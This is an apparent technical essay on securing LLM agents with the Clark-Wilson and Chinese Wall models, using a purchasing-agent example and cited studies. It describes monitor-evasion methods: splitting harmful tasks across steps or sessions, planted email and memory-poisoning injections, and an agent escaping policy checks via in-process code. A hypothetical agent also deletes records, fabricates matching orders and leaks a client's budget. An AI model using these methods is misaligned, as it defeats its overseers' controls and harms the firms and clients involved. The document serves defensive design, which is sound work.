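This works only if the entries are narrow. A coding agent needs to search for files, so a designer might allow "find", a standard search program. But "find" can also start other programs, so an agent that may use it with any options can run almost anything.

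The name of an action can also be too broad. In an example by Zheng and Yang, a firm approves a payment to a known merchant identified by a short alias. Another component translates the alias into a bank account number. If that component is faulty or hijacked, it inserts the attacker's account. A list of permitted tool names still lets the payment through, because the operation is a transfer. The monitor has to check the account that will receive the money.

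Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, try to generate narrow allow lists automatically. Their system, Conseca, has a language model write a fresh policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and other trusted information, but not incoming emails or files that could contain an attacker's instructions. Ordinary software then enforces the policy. One policy, for answering urgent work emails, let the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to company addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also forbade deleting any mail.

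They tested a prototype on 20 office tasks, with five trials:

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 of 20 |
| A fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| A fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0 of 20 |

The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy that forbids only deletion did not stop inappropriate actions of this kind. Conseca's policies reduced the number of completed tasks by about two in twenty, but they fitted the situation better than a fixed list did.

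But Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that these policies check individual actions "regardless of what actions came prior". Their example is that sending one email is harmless but flooding inboxes is not. They consider rules about whole sequences hard to write because these rules must cover many possible sequences of any length.

Hegelich and colleagues measured this gap by testing an idealised Conseca-style policy, which they assumed to be perfectly written for each task, against 12 five-stage attacks. The policy missed four, all of which stayed within what the task allowed. The sample is small and the researchers chose the attacks themselves, but the result separates flaws in how a policy is written from attacks that even a perfectly written policy misses. A better language model might write better policies, but these four attacks would still have got through.

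Wang and colleagues found a more extreme result for AgentSpec. In the team-chat setting, it reduced the success rate of single, obvious attacks to zero on all six language models. But when an attack split a harmful task into steps that were each permissible, AgentSpec never intervened, and 80% to 100% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final reply was not a refusal, which is weaker than confirming that damage occurred. The rates are all multiples of ten percentage points, so each model was probably run only about ten times. Neither problem affects the main observation that the rules never fired.

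In the same tests, an allow list that was too tight blocked harmless work. AgentSpec's list of approved recipients and other targets came from watching one model do harmless work, and it didn't always fit the way another model worked. It blocked between 50% and 90% of harmless team-chat runs with Llama and Mistral, two families of openly available models.

Splitting a task between sessions also gets around a list. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, who divided harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to an independent session. The models refused 88% to 96% of the complete tasks, but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. A monitor that looks at one session at a time would have the same trouble recognizing the harmful task.

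In fact, the purchasing agent has been working under an allow list all along, and the seventh laptop order was on it.

The firm could go further and approve whole sequences. For a single purchase, it might require the agent to raise the order, record the delivery, pay the invoice and notify the client, in that order. But the agent will often have several purchases under way at once. Four purchases with four steps each can interleave in 16!/(4!)⁴ = 63,063,000 ways, all of them legitimate. If the firm lists only a few, it turns the agent into a fixed program and loses most of the reason for using an agent.

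A single rule requiring each purchase to go through its four steps in order can replace all 63 million entries. To apply it, the monitor must record which purchase each call belongs to and which steps are complete. The rule would still let through the invoice for goods that nobody ordered, as long as the agent invents the missing records in the right order.

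## Does the Clark-Wilson model hold when an agent chooses the order of operations?

Clark and Wilson's 1987 model holds when an agent chooses its own order of operations, because it specifies what must be true of the records after each step, whatever the order. A firm can therefore use it without listing every acceptable sequence of purchases. However, someone must have written the right conditions, and every change to the records must go through a program that preserves them.

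### Well-formed transactions

Clark and Wilson based their "well-formed transaction", a constrained way of changing data, on bookkeeping. Bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct a mistake with a new entry instead of erasing it, so the books also recorded every correction. In double-entry bookkeeping, a check recorded in the cash account needs a matching entry in accounts payable. A clerk who can post only matched pairs can't unbalance the books, whatever order they post them in.

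Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, reprinted the paper along with comments that Clark and Wilson added after the workshop. The model has four basic terms:

- A **constrained data item (CDI)** is data whose validity the model protects, such as a ledger.
- An **unconstrained data item (UDI)** is data with no guarantee of validity, such as text that somebody types.
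- A **transformation procedure (TP)** is a certified program that takes the CDIs from one valid state to another, for example by posting a double entry.
- An **integrity verification procedure (IVP)** is a check that all CDIs are in a valid state, such as balancing the books.

Nine rules connect them. People carry out the certification rules, C1 to C5, and the computer carries out the enforcement rules, E1 to E4.

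| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP must correctly confirm that the CDIs are valid when it runs |
| C2 | Every TP must turn valid CDIs into valid CDIs, and the certifier lists which CDIs it may work on |
| C3 | The assignment of users to TPs must satisfy separation of duty |
| C4 | Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did |
| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI as input must either perform a valid change or do nothing, for any possible value |
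| E1 | Only TPs may change CDIs, and only the CDIs listed for them |
| E2 | Each user may run only listed TPs on listed CDIs |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP |
| E4 | Only the certifier may change these lists, and the certifier may not run what he or she certifies |

The enforcement rules need few changes to fit an agent, but the certification rules take much more work to adapt. For enforcement, each tool that alters the firm's records becomes a transformation procedure (TP), and the reference monitor stores entries such as "the purchasing agent may run the payment procedure on the payments ledger".

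### Why the order makes no difference

An invariant is a condition on a system's state that must hold after every operation. In *The Clark-Wilson Model*, Young gives the example of a bank, where the money at the start of the day, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, must equal the money at the end.

Let s be the state of all the protected data, and write I(s) when that state satisfies the invariant. Write p(s, x) for the state that TP p produces from s with input x. If the TP refuses the input, the state stays as it was. The model needs two facts:

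- I(s₀) holds, where s₀ is the starting state. An IVP checks this.
- If I(s) holds, then I(p(s, x)) holds, for every TP p, every state s and every input x. The certifier has to establish this.

Suppose an agent makes n calls. The initial state s₀ satisfies the invariant. Let sₖ be the state after k calls, so the next call produces sₖ₊₁ = p(sₖ, x). If sₖ satisfies the invariant, then by the second fact, so does sₖ₊₁. The invariant therefore holds after each of the n calls.

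The proof does not depend on who chose each call or why, so the invariant still holds if the agent plans as it goes, misreads its instructions or obeys an attacker's email. The proof also covers sequences that nobody foresaw, because the certifier examines procedures one at a time. With 32 tools and ten invariants, the certifier must prove 320 claims, and each additional tool adds ten. By comparison, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of ten calls to the 32 tools.

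The certifier has to consider every valid state, including states that normal work never reaches. For example, a deletion tool may be safe only because clerks always make a backup the night before. An agent may delete without making a backup first, so the tool itself has to check that one exists.

Recent systems for agents reuse this argument. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool and proves by induction that every reachable run preserves an invariant. The proof assumes that each step preserves the invariant, so someone still has to show this for each tool.

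Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, moves the check to the moment of change. Agents can only propose changes. A central program compares each proposal with a list of invariants, then commits or refuses it and logs the decision. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if a proposal results from hallucination or hostile instructions. Clark and Wilson had hoped for something like this, because they considered certification complex and prone to error and wanted later research to shift as much work as possible to enforcement.

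### The last copy of a record

In Li and colleagues' patent example, three permitted calls destroyed a document. Let n(r) be the number of readable copies of record r, and let the invariant be that n(r) ≥ 1 for every record.

| Call | Copies before | Copies after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the document into an archive | 1 | 2 | Run |
| Delete the original | 2 | 1 | Run |
| Delete all ZIP archives | 1 | 0 | Refuse |

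The deletion procedure rejects the third call. If the agent had deleted the archive first, the procedure would have allowed that and rejected the deletion of the original. The firm doesn't need a rule about archives or this sequence. The same invariant would have saved the delivery note that the purchasing agent deleted in two sessions, provided the procedure counted the copies in storage instead of relying on the out-of-date index.

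To uphold the invariant, the compression procedure should open the new archive and compare it with the original before counting it as a copy, because the archive may be damaged or nobody may know its password. Overwriting a file can also destroy the last copy, so the certifier has to examine every procedure that writes to the records, not just the one called "delete".

The invariant is also too strict for the purchasing firm, which has to dispose of old records eventually. The firm could limit it to records whose retention period hasn't ended. But then an agent that can change retention dates could shorten the period and delete the last copy, and both calls would preserve the revised invariant. To prevent this, the firm needs another condition on who may change a retention date and on what grounds.

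### Turning a rule about order into an invariant

The requirement that an invoice be approved before it is paid concerns the order of events, and an account's balance doesn't show whether anyone approved the last payment. Rule C4 offers a way to handle this, because Clark and Wilson treated the log as another CDI. Once the log is part of the protected state, the requirement becomes an invariant that every payment in the log comes after an approval of the same invoice.

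The payment procedure checks for the approval and does not pay without it. Since the log is append-only, no later call can remove an approval that a payment relied on. The induction then works as before.

This wording would still allow the agent to pay $5,000 on an invoice approved for $500, or to pay twice on a single approval. A better invariant requires each payment to have its own approval for the same invoice, amount and bank account.

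*Soteria* (2026) contains a rule of this type, which requires a booking agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves the induction step for such rules: if the trace so far complies and the system allows another call, the longer trace also complies. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, checks each call. If the agent fails to produce a compliant call within a set number of attempts, the system returns an error.

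Both systems keep the rule outside the tools. In the systems of 1987, every TP had to contain its own checks on what had already happened, and Clark and Wilson complained that this hid the policy inside the programs. A separate rule is easier to read and change. But an invariant of this kind can only stop calls, so it can't make the agent take a required action, such as paying an approved invoice by Friday.

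### Two agents, one budget

The induction assumes that transformation procedures (TPs) run one after another. Clark and Wilson put this assumption in a footnote and left the database to enforce it, but it matters a great deal when several agents run TPs at the same time.

Suppose the firm limits payments to $10,000 a day and has already spent $6,000. Two sub-agents each want to pay $3,000.

| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Total spent |
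|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $6,000 | | $6,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | Pays $3,000 | | $9,000 |
| 4 | | Pays $3,000 | $12,000 |

Each sub-agent calculates that its payment will bring the total to $9,000, which is within the limit, but the two payments together take the total $2,000 over it. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. More careful checking doesn't help, because neither agent can see the other's payment.

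Atomic reservation fixes this by checking the limit and reserving the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If u is the money already spent and r is the money reserved for payments under way, the invariant is u + r ≤ 10,000. When A requests $3,000, the ledger computes 6,000 + 0 + 3,000 = 9,000 and sets r to 3,000. When B requests $3,000, the ledger computes 6,000 + 3,000 + 3,000 = 12,000 and rejects the request. After A's payment goes through, the $3,000 moves from r to u and the sum stays the same.

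*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, distinguishes a reservation, which holds part of the budget, from a preflight check, which can reject an operation that is too large but holds nothing. When the outcome of a payment is unknown, the system releases the reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the operation may have gone through and there is no better measurement, the system charges the maximum. This can leave money unused, but it avoids the risk of spending it twice.

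The firm could also split the remaining $4,000 in advance, giving each sub-agent $2,000. Total spending then cannot exceed $4,000, even without a shared ledger, but both $3,000 payments fail although there was enough money for one. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, reports the same trade-off in a test with three concurrent sub-agents. Each sub-agent's language model call was estimated to need up to 31 units of budget. With 33 units each, all three finished, using only 69 units in total. An even split of a 60-unit budget would have given each 20 units, less than the estimate.

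Budget procedures also have to satisfy C5 for every possible input. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that lets an agent pass part of its allowance to another agent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could hand over −$50 and end up with $150. The next version rejected negative amounts. An agent might enter a negative allowance even though an ordinary user probably never would.

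### Conditions nobody wrote

If the firm has a written rule that orders for a client must stay within the client's budget, the order procedure rejects the seventh batch of laptops. Without that rule, the agent can overspend even if every procedure is correct. Sterling explicitly excludes this problem from the theorem. A system with a badly specified invariant will keep enforcing that invariant.

Records can also satisfy every invariant and still be false. When the purchasing agent invents an order and a delivery to match a stranger's invoice, all the entries agree. Clark and Wilson described a person committing the same fraud by ordering from a fictitious company and paying it without receiving anything. The books balance, but the recorded stock no longer matches the real stock.

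Clark and Wilson's main remedy was separation of duty (rule C3). They also wanted the integrity verification procedure (IVP) to compare the records with the outside world, as an auditor does when counting stock. An audit would find the missing laptops, though only after the firm had paid for them. Clark and Wilson accepted that detection might come late and thought the prospect of it would still deter people. It's less clear that the prospect of a later audit would deter an AI agent.

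Some data can't be compared with anything outside the system. Clark and Wilson mentioned forecasts, which nobody can check until the time has passed, and suggested that their model may work best where data can be checked against an external reality. An agent's ranking of suppliers by reliability has the same problem. The firm can check that the ranking includes every supplier, but it would have to wait for late deliveries to find out whether the ranking was accurate.

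### Tools that nobody can certify

A shell that can write to the ledger can't be a transformation procedure (TP), because rule C5 requires a TP to make only valid changes, or none, for any possible input, and some commands would wipe the ledger. A database tool that runs whatever query the agent writes fails for the same reason. Testing the commands that the agent usually writes isn't enough to certify either tool, because C5 also covers the unusual ones.

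The simplest response is to keep such tools away from the protected data. An agent can analyse copies of invoices in a shell on a separate machine, and a narrow procedure must then check the results, which are treated as UDIs. When the agent needs to change live records, the firm can offer specific procedures such as "correct an invoice date".

Another option is to let the tool run and inspect the result before it becomes permanent. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's calls into a transaction and checks a set of invariants before committing it. If the check fails, it undoes reversible changes. It holds back irreversible effects, such as an outgoing payment, until the check succeeds. This suits a database query better than a negotiation, because an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can continue has to commit its message first and can't take it back.

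Agents can also write new procedures. Clark and Wilson thought a user who could create a TP and run it without certification would defeat their model. Their most basic separation rule bars anyone who creates or certifies a TP from running it on production data. A purchasing agent that writes a script to correct 2,000 invoices may therefore try it on a copy, but someone else has to certify the script, and even then the agent may not run it on the live records. This severely restricts agents that are useful largely because they write code. Sterling's design offers a way around the restriction for changes to protected data, because the script can only propose changes and the central program checks them all. The agent must still have no way to edit the list of invariants.

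That last condition can fail in the implementation. *Agenra* (2026), an authorization language for agents, lets the agent request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals. The software that makes the decisions has machine-checked proofs. But it keeps the agent out using objects inside a running Python program, which don't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same process might get around the policy without breaking a proven rule.

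Finally, some harmful actions don't change the protected data. When the agent tells a supplier what the client can afford, the ledger, the vendor register and the archives all remain valid.

### Certifying effects instead of programs

A firm can't inspect the program behind another company's web service, so it can't certify the service as a transformation procedure. Wei and Xiong propose instead certifying a description of the effects each call can have. Their model, AGAC (Agentic Access Control), defines an effect as a consequence such as reading a file, disclosing data to a particular recipient or spending a sum of money.

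An effect contract κ(c) is a signed list of every effect that a call c could have. The contract is sound if it includes every effect that occurs, that is, if Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c). Before the task starts, the user or the firm grants a set C of permitted effects. The monitor allows a call only if the call has a contract and κ(c) ⊆ C.

Suppose the firm permits the agent to send a summary to Alice, and a document contains an instruction to copy Bob. The contract for a message to Bob includes disclosing the summary to him, which the grant doesn't permit, so the monitor refuses the message. If the mail service can certify only that it sends messages to somebody, the contract covers more than the grant permits, and the monitor refuses the message to Alice as well.

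Wei and Xiong prove five results, each with its own conditions.

| Result | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, delegation | A chain of sub-agents can't obtain effects outside the original grant | Authentic grants and credentials, and a check on every effect |
| T2, data | Nothing the agent reads can enlarge the set of permitted effects | Authority arrives only through signed channels, and a check on every effect |
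| T3, soundness | Every effect that occurs is in the grant | Sound and authentic contracts, and a check on every effect |
| T4, budgets | Committed spending stays within the budget despite sub-agents and retries | Atomic reservations, a ledger that refuses when it is unavailable, and a way to recognise retries |
| T5, composition | A chain of checkpoints in different systems loses no restriction | Sound checkpoints, and labels and restrictions that keep their meaning between systems |

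T4 is the most useful of these results for compositional harm. The others limit which effects may occur, but a grant is an unordered set, and Wei and Xiong say they ignore order when estimating a plan's effects. "Delete the original" and "delete the archive" can both belong to the grant, and T3 still holds if the agent does both. AGAC can attach an obligation to a grant, such as a manager's approval before release, and it uses labels to limit where data may go. To protect the last copy of a document, the firm would still need an invariant on the state.

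T4 also applies only within one task. An agent that divides its work into three tasks, each with a budget of $10,000, can spend $30,000. Wei and Xiong address this with a further budget that covers all of the principal's tasks together.

The hardest condition to meet is that the contracts are true. For services that outsiders can't inspect, people would have to assemble contracts from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and could miss something. The signature proves who wrote the contract, not that it is complete. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes the same weakness in a defence that hides dangerous tools from agents, because the defence moves the need for trust to the tools' descriptions. *Agenra* has a proven core, but it also relies on the application to describe each tool's effects correctly.

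AGAC is also a specification that nobody has yet measured in deployment. Wei and Xiong proposed ways to evaluate it, including counting the approvals a user has to give per task, but have not reported results. They acknowledge that its overhead is unknown and could keep people from using it.

### Treating the agent's output as unverified input

In the 1987 paper, text that a user types is a UDI because the user could have typed anything. A language model's output belongs in the same category. The supplier name, account number and amount in a proposed tool call are UDIs even if the agent has read only trusted files, because the agent can make mistakes without an attacker.

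The Clark-Wilson model lets the purchasing agent keep working where Biba's low-water mark would stop it. Clark and Wilson objected that Biba relied on a security officer or trusted process outside the model to upgrade data, although data entry is the most common thing a business system does. In their model, the officer instead certifies how data is upgraded. An agent that has just opened a stranger's quote can therefore still raise an order, provided the order procedure checks that the supplier is registered, the client has requested the goods and the price fits the budget.

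Such checks can reject an account number with the wrong number of digits, but not a correctly formatted number that belongs to a thief. To find out whose account it is, a procedure needs evidence from a source other than the message that supplied the number, and endorsement should depend on that evidence.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies this to notes that an agent saves in one session and uses in another. An attacker can hide where a note came from by getting the agent to paraphrase a hostile web page, so that the note looks like the agent's own, by getting a trusted tool to repeat the attacker's text, or by planting several copies that seem to confirm one another.

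Louck's system records the origin of each item when it enters memory, and anything derived from an untrusted item remains untrusted. An untrusted item can't determine a payment, a changed setting or the destination of data unless at least two independent trusted principals confirm the value. For bank details, these might be the firm's own register and the bank's confirmation service. Without that confirmation, the user has to authorise the exact action, and the authorisation works only once. Louck traces the two-principal rule to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

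In tests with eight language models, agents without a defence carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the origin. With Louck's system, both rates were zero, and agents still completed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. The system also blocked four attacks from other researchers' work in all 1,152 trials. Those attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against undefended agents.

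The zeros show that the software applied the rule correctly, but they depend on the rule's assumptions. In the main tests, attackers could not forge an item's origin or control two trusted sources. When Louck gave attackers two independent sources in a separate test on three models, 67% of attacks succeeded. Two sources that shared an upstream provider were just as dangerous if the monitor counted them separately, but no attacks succeeded when it counted them as one. The firm therefore has to know where its sources get their information.

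The rule also makes some tasks less convenient. A new supplier won't be in the firm's register, so a person may have to confirm its first payment. When Louck removed the option of endorsement, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. The study doesn't cover memory shared between agents, through which the forged bank details reached the purchasing firm's payments.

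### Approving one exact action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate authority for three parts of an action: its protected fields, such as the recipient or file path; the effect of any content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a database query; and the decision to make the call. For example, confirming an account number doesn't settle whether the agent should make the payment, or make it twice.

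A coding agent might read an error log that names a faulty file. A trusted program can check the file's path and release it for use as the path in a later call. The log may not determine which tool the agent calls, whether the change is approved or whether the agent tries again. The agent can quote the log in a comment, but if another agent later reads the comment, the system treats it as untrusted again.

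The system then ties all three authorisations to one record of the exact action, including the state of the files or database it will change. If the action or that state changes after approval, the record no longer matches and the call fails. The permission to make the call also works only once, so an email that persuades the agent to repeat a payment doesn't authorise the second payment.

This goes further than the 1987 rules, which connect a user with a program and a set of data but leave the inputs to the program. It also offers a way to approve individual uses of a tool that nobody could certify as a whole. For a database query, a validator examines the parsed statement, its parameters and the tables it may change. For a shell command, trusted code builds the command and a sandbox limits what it can reach. The certifier then has to certify the validator instead of the shell, which is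 more manageable if the firm permits only a few kinds of command.

In 400 test runs on software repositories, agents completed 231 tasks safely, or 58%, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call. The other runs show some of the ways in which such a strict system can fail to get work done:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The system could not parse the agent's output | 73 |
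| The proposed effect received no authorisation | 61 |
| An authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

Executing a harmful change doesn't count as "unauthorised" here if a validator approved it, and Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about the completeness of validators. The result is good evidence that the executed actions were the ones approved, but weaker evidence that they were harmless.

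### What the designer must still specify

The purchasing firm has to supply the invariants and the certified procedures. A first draft might look like this:

| Invariant | Procedures that could break it | What the firm has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for each client stay within its budget | Raising orders, changing budgets | Which orders count towards which budget |
| Each payment has its own earlier approval for the same invoice, amount and account | Paying invoices | Who may approve, and whether a changed invoice needs a new approval |
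| Every record within its retention period has a readable copy | Managing archives, changing retention dates | What counts as readable, and who may change the dates |
| Two independent sources have confirmed each vendor's bank details | Creating or updating vendors | Which sources are independent |

Sterling suggests deriving invariants from an organisation's written policies and from the conditions that must hold before each step of its work. A language model can draft the list. An expert then follows a record through every stage and looks for changes that should be impossible but that no invariant prevents. For an invoice, this means asking at each stage what could happen next, including things no clerk would try.

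Certification then has to cover each procedure for every valid state and every input. The firm must also block every other route to the protected data, including an administrator's direct access to the database. When a developer changes the payment procedure, the proof about the old version doesn't apply to the new one, so someone other than the agent has to certify it again.

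## Can a Chinese Wall policy stop an agent from combining what it may read separately?

Clark and Wilson's rules protect the state of a firm's records, and reading a file leaves that state unchanged. The purchasing agent could study the confidential files of two competing clients and use one client's plans against the other without making an invalid entry. A Chinese Wall policy prevents this by refusing access to the second client's files. It works however the agent plans its tasks, because the refusal depends only on what the agent has already read. But the firm must record which clients compete, and the monitor must track everything the agent has read, including through other sessions and sub-agents.

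### How the wall works

Brewer and Nash call a single file an object. All the files about one company form that company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. A principal may access at most one dataset in each conflict class.

A system can enforce the Chinese Wall policy alongside the Clark-Wilson model by requiring each request to pass both the wall and rule E2, the list of who may run which programs on which data.

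The system keeps a table N with a row for every principal and a column for every object. N(u, c) is true if principal u has ever accessed object c, and every entry starts out false. Write x(c) for the conflict class of c and y(c) for its dataset. The read rule, called "simple security", lets u access object r only if every object c that u has already accessed satisfies:

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

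So each earlier object must either concern the same company as r or belong to a different conflict class. When the system grants access, N(u, r) becomes true and stays true.

Suppose the purchasing firm's clients include Alder and Birch, which are rival hotel chains, and Cedar, which runs hospitals.

| The agent's request | Clients already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alder's budget | None | Allow |
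| Read Cedar's requirements | Alder | Allow, because hospitals are in another class |
| Read Alder's requirements | Alder, Cedar | Allow, because Alder is already inside the wall |
| Read Birch's budget | Alder, Cedar | Refuse |

Without the last refusal, the agent might learn that Alder can pay at most $30,000 for a batch of discounted laptops and then offer $30,001 on behalf of Birch. If the agent had opened Birch's file first, the monitor would have refused Alder's.

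Brewer and Nash's first two theorems show that the rule works as intended. T1 states that after accessing an object, a principal can access only the same company's dataset and datasets in other conflict classes. T2 states that a principal can access at most one dataset in each class. To hold files from two companies in the same class, a principal would have to open one company's files first. N would then contain that access, so the rule would refuse access to the other company's files. This argument applies to any sequence of requests, including one that nobody foresaw.

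The Chinese Wall policy suits an agent because nobody has to decide in advance which clients it will work for. Brewer and Nash compared their policy with fixed permissions, which would give each analyst a permitted set of companies from the start. With three conflict classes of three companies each, there are 27 such sets. If a colleague falls ill and a manager wants to move an analyst to a different company, the manager has to know whether the analyst has already opened a rival's file, which fixed permissions don't record.

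T3 states that a class with n datasets needs at least n principals for every dataset to be accessible to someone. Even n may not be enough, because principals are free to choose, and several might choose the same company and leave nobody for its rival. An agent could also shut itself out of Alder's work by opening Birch's file during a careless search.

### Copying data past the wall

The read rule alone does not stop an agent from getting a competitor's information indirectly. Suppose one agent works for Alder and Cedar, a second works for Birch and Cedar, and both follow the read rule. The first agent copies Alder's budget into Cedar's file, perhaps as a price comparison. When the second agent opens Cedar's file, it has information about both hotel chains, Alder and Birch.

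Brewer and Nash block this with a write rule. A principal may write to an object only if the read rule allows access to it and the principal can read no unsanitised object in any dataset other than the one it is writing to. Sanitised data are company data disguised so that nobody can tell which company they concern, and they are kept in a special dataset that everyone may read. The first agent has read Alder's unsanitised budget, so it can't write to Cedar's file.

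This rule implies T4, which states that unsanitised information never leaves its own dataset. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) thought the original proof reached its conclusion too quickly, and checked a more careful version by computer. They describe information flow as a chain: a principal reads object o₁ and writes o₂, then the same or another principal reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. The write rule requires o₂ to be in the same dataset as o₁ unless o₁ is sanitised. If o₁ is unsanitised, then so is o₂, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

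Like Biba's theorem, this holds for any number of principals acting in any order. Combined with T2, it also means a principal can't collect two rivals' secrets through intermediaries inside the system.

### The price of the write rule

A principal that has read unsanitised files from two companies can't write anywhere. Suppose the agent has read such files from both Alder and Cedar. It can't write to Alder's dataset because it has read Cedar's files, and it can't write to Cedar's because it has read Alder's. It can't write to any other dataset either, because both companies' files lie outside it.

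The policy also restricts an agent that works for a single client. After reading Alder's budget, the agent can still create orders for Alder if the firm stores them in Alder's dataset. But it can't add a supplier to a vendor register that every client's agent may read, because the new entry might reveal something about Alder.

The 1989 model doesn't cover recipients outside the system, so the firm has to decide how to treat mail to suppliers. If a supplier's mailbox counts as a separate dataset, an agent that has read Alder's file can't ask the supplier for a quote. If it counts as part of Alder's dataset, the agent can ask, but it can also tell the supplier that Alder has $30,000 to spend. The wall was meant to separate clients, so it is little help in deciding what a supplier needs to know about one of them.

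The agent can also lose write access in the middle of a job. If it opens Cedar's file while working on an order for Alder, it can no longer finish the order. Capozucca and colleagues point out that the original model revokes this permission implicitly. They suggest that a system could warn the user before such a read, or refuse the read so that the user keeps write access. A warning would also help an agent, which could then finish Alder's order before opening Cedar's file.

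A Chinese Wall policy can fail if implementers check the write rule only when a principal first gets write access. Capozucca and colleagues tested a read rule that left existing write permissions in place, and used their software to show that it breaks the write rule and allows a conflict of interest. They also mention a Unix version of the Chinese Wall that replaces the original write rule with its own mechanism.

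Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, considered the ban on writing unacceptable in any system that does more than let people read files. Sandhu argued that Brewer and Nash had confused people with the programs they run. A dishonest consultant can pass secrets to a rival by telephone, which no write rule can prevent. The rule is useful against a doctored program that copies data without the consultant's knowledge, so it should restrict each program separately.

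In Sandhu's version, each file has a label with one slot for every conflict class. If the first slot is for hotels and the second is for hospitals, Alder's files have the label [Alder, –], Cedar's have [–, Cedar], and public files have [–, –]. Combining two labels fills in the empty slots, so a report based on both clients' files gets [Alder, Cedar]. If the labels name different companies in the same slot, as Alder's and Birch's do, the result is a special label, SYSHIGH, which no user or session may have.

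A consultant's clearance fills up as he or she reads, and it serves as the permanent record. Each working session has a fixed label within that clearance and follows two rules:

- It may read a file only if the session's label includes every company in the file's label.
- It may write to a file only if the file's label includes every company in the session's label.

A consultant with clearance [Alder, Cedar] can therefore update Alder's files in one session and Cedar's in another. A third session, labeled with both companies, can read both sets of files but can write only to files labeled with both. The consultant may remember Alder's secrets while working on Cedar's files, and Sandhu trusts people not to misuse those secrets.

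Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxed the write rule differently, by letting the conflicts change as data move. For example, if an agent copied Alder's budget into Cedar's file, that agent could keep working, but Cedar's file might become off limits to anyone working for Birch. Capozucca and colleagues discuss a similar policy and note that one principal's write could then remove another principal's read access.

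### Whose history counts?

Brewer and Nash warned against treating each combination of a person and a program as a separate subject, because a person could then read Alder's files with one program and Birch's with another. Each row of N would show access to only one hotel chain, even though the same person had read both chains' files.

Sub-agents create the same problem. Suppose a coordinating agent, asked to compare what the firm's hotel clients need, sends one sub-agent to read Alder's file and another to read Birch's, then receives both reports. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Information Patterns* includes a design that permanently records which datasets each agent has accessed. That record would not show that the coordinator had received information from both files unless reading another agent's report also counted as access.

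The firm could give the coordinator and all its sub-agents a single row in N, so the request for Birch's file fails. Labeling the reports is more flexible. A coordinator that accepts the report on Alder takes on Alder's label, and the monitor then withholds the report on Birch. The two sub-agents can still finish their own clients' orders, provided neither sends confidential details back.

Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, also requires every program that a session starts to inherit the session's label. An agent that has read Alder's file therefore can't start a clean sub-agent for Birch. This is sensible because the agent's instructions to the sub-agent might contain something from Alder's file.

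*APPA* (2026), a system that controls how information moves through agents, lets an agent run a restrictive call in a child branch, so that the restriction falls on the child's label. It also supports rules that forbid a call if a certain event has already happened. Once that event is in the history, the agent cannot remove it. Only an authority registered for the purpose can grant an exception, which covers a single call. The purchasing firm could use this to let a manager approve an unusual request while keeping the policy in force for other calls.

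Starting a new session is a harder case. The wall around a human analyst has to last because the analyst remembers the file, but software can be made to forget. If the firm erases everything the agent learned about Alder, a new session can work for Birch without combining the two clients' secrets. By T3, a firm with ten competing clients needs at least ten separate principals, which is expensive with human analysts but may be cheap with agent sessions.

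However, the new session must really be separate. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that agents keep memory across sessions, tools and platforms. A session working for Alder might save a note that "hotel chains won't pay more than $30,000 for laptops", and a session working for Birch might load it two days later. The note needs Alder's label, and the monitor has to keep it out of Birch's session. *SPA* (2026) explains that in some existing designs, the label on an agent's context combines the labels of everything the planner has seen. If saved notes inherited that label, the monitor would block this one even if the agent had reworded Alder's file.

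Some channels carry no labels, as when one program signals to another by using up the computer's memory. Sandhu's 1993 paper gives this example and puts such channels outside the scope of these models. The OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged messages through a software repository.

The identity in the firm's login system may not match any of these boundaries. A human employee is easy to recognise as one principal, but Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that an agent service may run many tasks. If the whole service has one row in N, the first task for Alder bars every later task for Birch, while a separate row for each tool call would block nothing. A better unit for a row is everything that shares a context or a memory, together with the sub-agents that report to it.

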